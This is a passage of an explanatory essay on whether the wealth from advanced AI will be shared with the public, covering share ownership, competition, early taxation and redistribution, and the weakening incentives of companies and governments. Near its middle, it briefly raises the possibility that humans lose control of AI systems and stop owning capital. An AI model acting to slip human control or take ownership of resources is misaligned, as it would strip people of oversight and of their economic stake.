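Owning part of the economy would make people less dependent. Alexander points out that $25,000 in shares today would be worth $2.5 million after hundredfold growth. But according to Trammell and Patel, 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Even if everyone were given shares, poorer people might sell theirs. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* notes that allowing such sales is a choice. A law could forbid them, as the John Lewis trust does.

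### Competition could pass on the gains

Companies may spread the gains from AI without any goodwill, because competition forces them to cut prices. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. The rest went to other people, mostly through lower prices. In the twentyfold example, by contrast, the owners keep 98% and give away 2%.

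Nordhaus's figure is an average across an economy in which most firms had rivals. A company with no close competitor in AI could keep much more. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist charges more for AI, so other firms adopt it more slowly. This protects some workers' wages for a while, but the country produces less and has less to redistribute.

Low prices also help only people who have money. If someone's income falls from $50,000 to $5,000, prices have to fall by 90% for that person to be able to buy as much as before, and no price cut helps someone with no income. In the period Nordhaus studied, most customers earned wages, and rising productivity usually raised those wages.

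Companies as a group have a reason to make sure customers have money, but a single company has little reason to do so. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who earned $50,000 a year and spent $100 of it on the firm's products. The firm saves $50,000 in wages, less whatever the AI costs, and loses $100 in sales, while other businesses lose the rest of the worker's spending. Faivre and Cen cite the economists Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that this justifies a tax on automation. In the 1860s, a single manufacturer had the same reason not to pay for schools.

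### Voters could act while they still have power

People in democracies don't have to rely on goodwill yet, because they can vote for taxes or public ownership while employers and governments still need them. Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that voters should do this early. If governments wait until mass unemployment makes redistribution popular, AI's owners may already be powerful enough to avoid paying.

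Huang and Manning want governments to spread skills, computing power and ownership in advance, partly through national funds that hold shares in AI companies. They think this would make people "participants" in the economy instead of "dependents". Their examples include the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education and loans for homes and businesses. But the veterans had just fought a war, and the economy needed their skills, so the GI Bill doesn't show that governments will invest in people whose work has no value.

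Companies might also have reasons to agree early to share, since a promise gives up little while the gains are uncertain. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a safety argument with a model in which two rivals rush to release a dangerous AI system because the winner takes everything. If the winner has to give the loser a large enough share, neither gains by rushing. But this only requires the rivals to share with each other, so the public might still get nothing.

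Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, while most other bills need a larger one to overcome a Senate filibuster. They also warn that companies may move taxable activity abroad or lobby for loopholes. Trammell and Patel argue that once AI can replace all labour, only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become far more generous than ever before. Governments competing to attract AI companies would find it hard to agree on such a tax. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) notes that Trammell and Patel's argument involves many separate questions, including how fast machines wear out and who ends up paying a tax.

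Drago and Laine doubt that voters will redistribute much. They cite the historian Walter Scheidel's conclusion that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and almost never from deliberate political choice. Scheidel's evidence mostly concerns wealth that people already had. It may be easier to claim part of a fortune before anybody has made it, although powerful countries can rewrite such a claim before it pays anything, as they did with the deep-seabed treaty.

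A law passed now would also need somebody to enforce it later. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander accepts that cheap AI labour would remove a major reason for governments to serve their citizens, but expects existing democracies to survive for at least a while. If a democracy collapsed and its ruler controlled automated courts and police, people might own shares in AI companies but be unable to collect the dividends. Early commitments therefore need to cover who controls the AI that governments use, as well as who owns the companies. People would also have to keep control of the AI systems. *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, questions the assumption that humans would go on owning the capital.

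### Companies and states

Companies would probably lose their old reasons to share before governments did. A company can stop hiring as soon as AI is cheaper than workers, and the workers it no longer needs have no vote in its decisions. Competition also limits how much a company can give away, although it pushes down prices too. But a company still needs a government to protect its property, and that government can tax it, so what happens to the government's incentives matters more.

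A democratic government would still need votes after it stopped needing income tax from workers. Taxes on companies supplied about 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that governments will have less reason to care about their people as the share of revenue they collect from AI approaches those levels.

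A government could share the gains from AI by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the government for money just when it no longer depended on them for taxes. The more it redistributed, the more power it would have over the people it paid.

Drago and Laine also fear that a country which taxed AI to pay its people would fall behind other countries. The cost might be fairly small. Suppose a country invests half its output and grows by 20% a year, with growth proportional to investment. If it shifted 2% of output from investment to the public, growth would fall to 19.2%. After twenty years, its economy would be about 13% smaller than that of a rival that gave nothing. This could matter in a close military contest, but it probably wouldn't force most governments to abandon their people. Replacing wages early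 in the transition would cost much more.

Foreigners are in the weakest position. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by giving their underused workers modern machines and methods. Trammell and Patel expect this growth to slow or end once machines can run without workers, with countries' relative incomes ending up roughly proportional to the capital they started with. People in countries with little capital would then depend on help from governments they can't vote for and companies that no longer need their labour.
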